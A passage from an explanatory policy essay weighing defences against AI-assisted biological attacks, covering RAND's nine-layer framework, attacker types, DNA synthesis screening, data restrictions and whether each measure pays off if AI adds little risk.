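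The case for these defences depends little on Amodei's forecast, as an invented example shows. Suppose natural pandemics have a 2 percent chance of occurring each year and kill 2.5 million people on average, which gives 50,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti estimates that deliberate epidemics add 2,000 expected deaths a year without advanced AI and 14,000 with it. A package of defences that prevented 10 percent of all these deaths would save 5,200 lives a year without advanced AI and 6,400 with it. At Righetti's value per life, the package would be worth up to $46 billion a year if the forecast is wrong and $56 billion if it is right, so the forecast changes the decision only if the cost falls between those two figures.

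The example may understate the difference, because an attacker could release a disease in several places at once or choose one with no vaccine. It also assumes that the defences work equally well against natural and deliberate outbreaks.

### Nine layers for different attackers

In August 2026 RAND published an analysis of how to combine these defences. It recommends nine measures to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attacks. The lead author, Steph Guerra, said that most dangerous thresholds in AI's biological abilities "have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

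RAND's analysis covers only disasters at least about ten times the scale of COVID-19, and it concentrates on preventing a release. COVID-19's official death toll is about 7 million, so the threshold would be roughly 70 million deaths. Measures that make sense against a disaster of that size might cost too much for a smaller one.

RAND divided possible attackers into six types, from individuals or small groups with few resources to states that nearly match the United States in AI and biology. A lone attacker with little training depends on other people for information and materials, so refusing either may be enough to stop them. A state can train its own scientists and build its own laboratories, so outsiders mostly can't block it, but it is easier to deter because they can threaten its territory, leaders and economy. Groups with a strong ideology are often harder to deter than states but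 easier to block, because they may accept punishment or even welcome death, yet still need supplies.

Synthesis screening is therefore mainly a defence against lone attackers and small groups, who are also the attackers Amodei forecasts AI will make more numerous. It would do much less to stop a state-backed programme, such as the one some reviewers suspected was behind Anthropic's misuse cases. To deter a state, other governments need to be able to work out who was responsible for an attack and respond convincingly.

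RAND also counts public health preparedness as deterrence, since a state has less reason to use a weapon that its target can quickly contain. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report on securing the United States, takes up the same idea. Preparedness is unlikely to deter someone who wants to kill at random and doesn't much care how many people die, but it would still limit the harm they did.

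Several weak layers of protection can add up to strong protection. If each of nine layers independently stopped 20 percent of the attempts that reached it, together they would stop about 87 percent (1 − 0.8⁹). Real layers are not independent, because a skilled and patient attacker who gets past one is more likely to get past the next. The true figure would probably be lower, and lowest for the most dangerous attackers.

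Sharing information would make the layers more useful. An AI company might see suspicious questions and a DNA supplier a strange order, and neither might seem alarming alone. RAND suggests pooling such signs so that investigators can notice a pattern. But more organisations would then see what innocent scientists ask and buy, and since nearly all flagged users are innocent, a badly run system would wrongly cast suspicion on many people.

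Guerra also wants tiered access to the biological data most open to misuse, so that legitimate scientists can still work with it. Drug companies already keep much of their data private. Restricting what universities now publish would be harder and would slow research that depends on open data. Several of RAND's measures would be less effective if only the United States adopted them, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

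### Which measures are worth their cost if the forecast is wrong

Each measure can be judged by whether it would still be worth paying for if AI never lets many more people carry out biological attacks.

| Measure | If the forecast is wrong | If the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, vaccines, protective equipment and clean air | Worth a large sum because of natural outbreaks | Worth somewhat more |
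| Mandatory synthesis screening | Probably worth its fairly low cost | Much more valuable, if the methods keep up |
| Review of the riskiest experiments | Worth it to prevent accidents, if the rules are clear | More valuable, since more people could misuse the results |
| Deterring states | Worth it, since states built such weapons before AI | Changes little, because the forecast is about new attackers |
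| Pooling warning signs | Only a small, cheap system is easy to justify | A larger system may be worth the loss of privacy |
| Restricting biological data and tools | Hard to justify beyond the most dangerous data | Wider limits may be justified |

Of the cheap measures, screening is the closest to break-even if AI adds no risk. In Righetti's main example, AI makes an epidemic about seven times as likely. If RAND Europe's estimate already assumed a risk that high, and all the benefits came from preventing attacks, then without AI they would fall from €5.5 billion to about €0.8 billion, slightly less than the €0.9 billion cost. But some of the benefits come from preventing accidents, which can happen without AI, and the costs may be lower than RAND Europe assumed. Screening is therefore probably worth its cost even without AI, but by a much smaller margin than outbreak defences.

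The case for restricting data depends heavily on the forecast. Restrictions are certain to hinder many scientists, and they are meant to prevent misuse by a few people who, if the forecast is wrong, could not use the data anyway. Governments could limit the burden by starting with a small amount of the most dangerous new data, since they can widen access later but can't recall a file that people have already copied.

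The time a measure takes to put in place matters as well as its cost. A government could tighten customer checks within months of learning that beginners had started to succeed in the laboratory. It could not build vaccine factories or refit the ventilation of a country's hospitals that quickly, so it should start those measures before it knows whether beginners can succeed.
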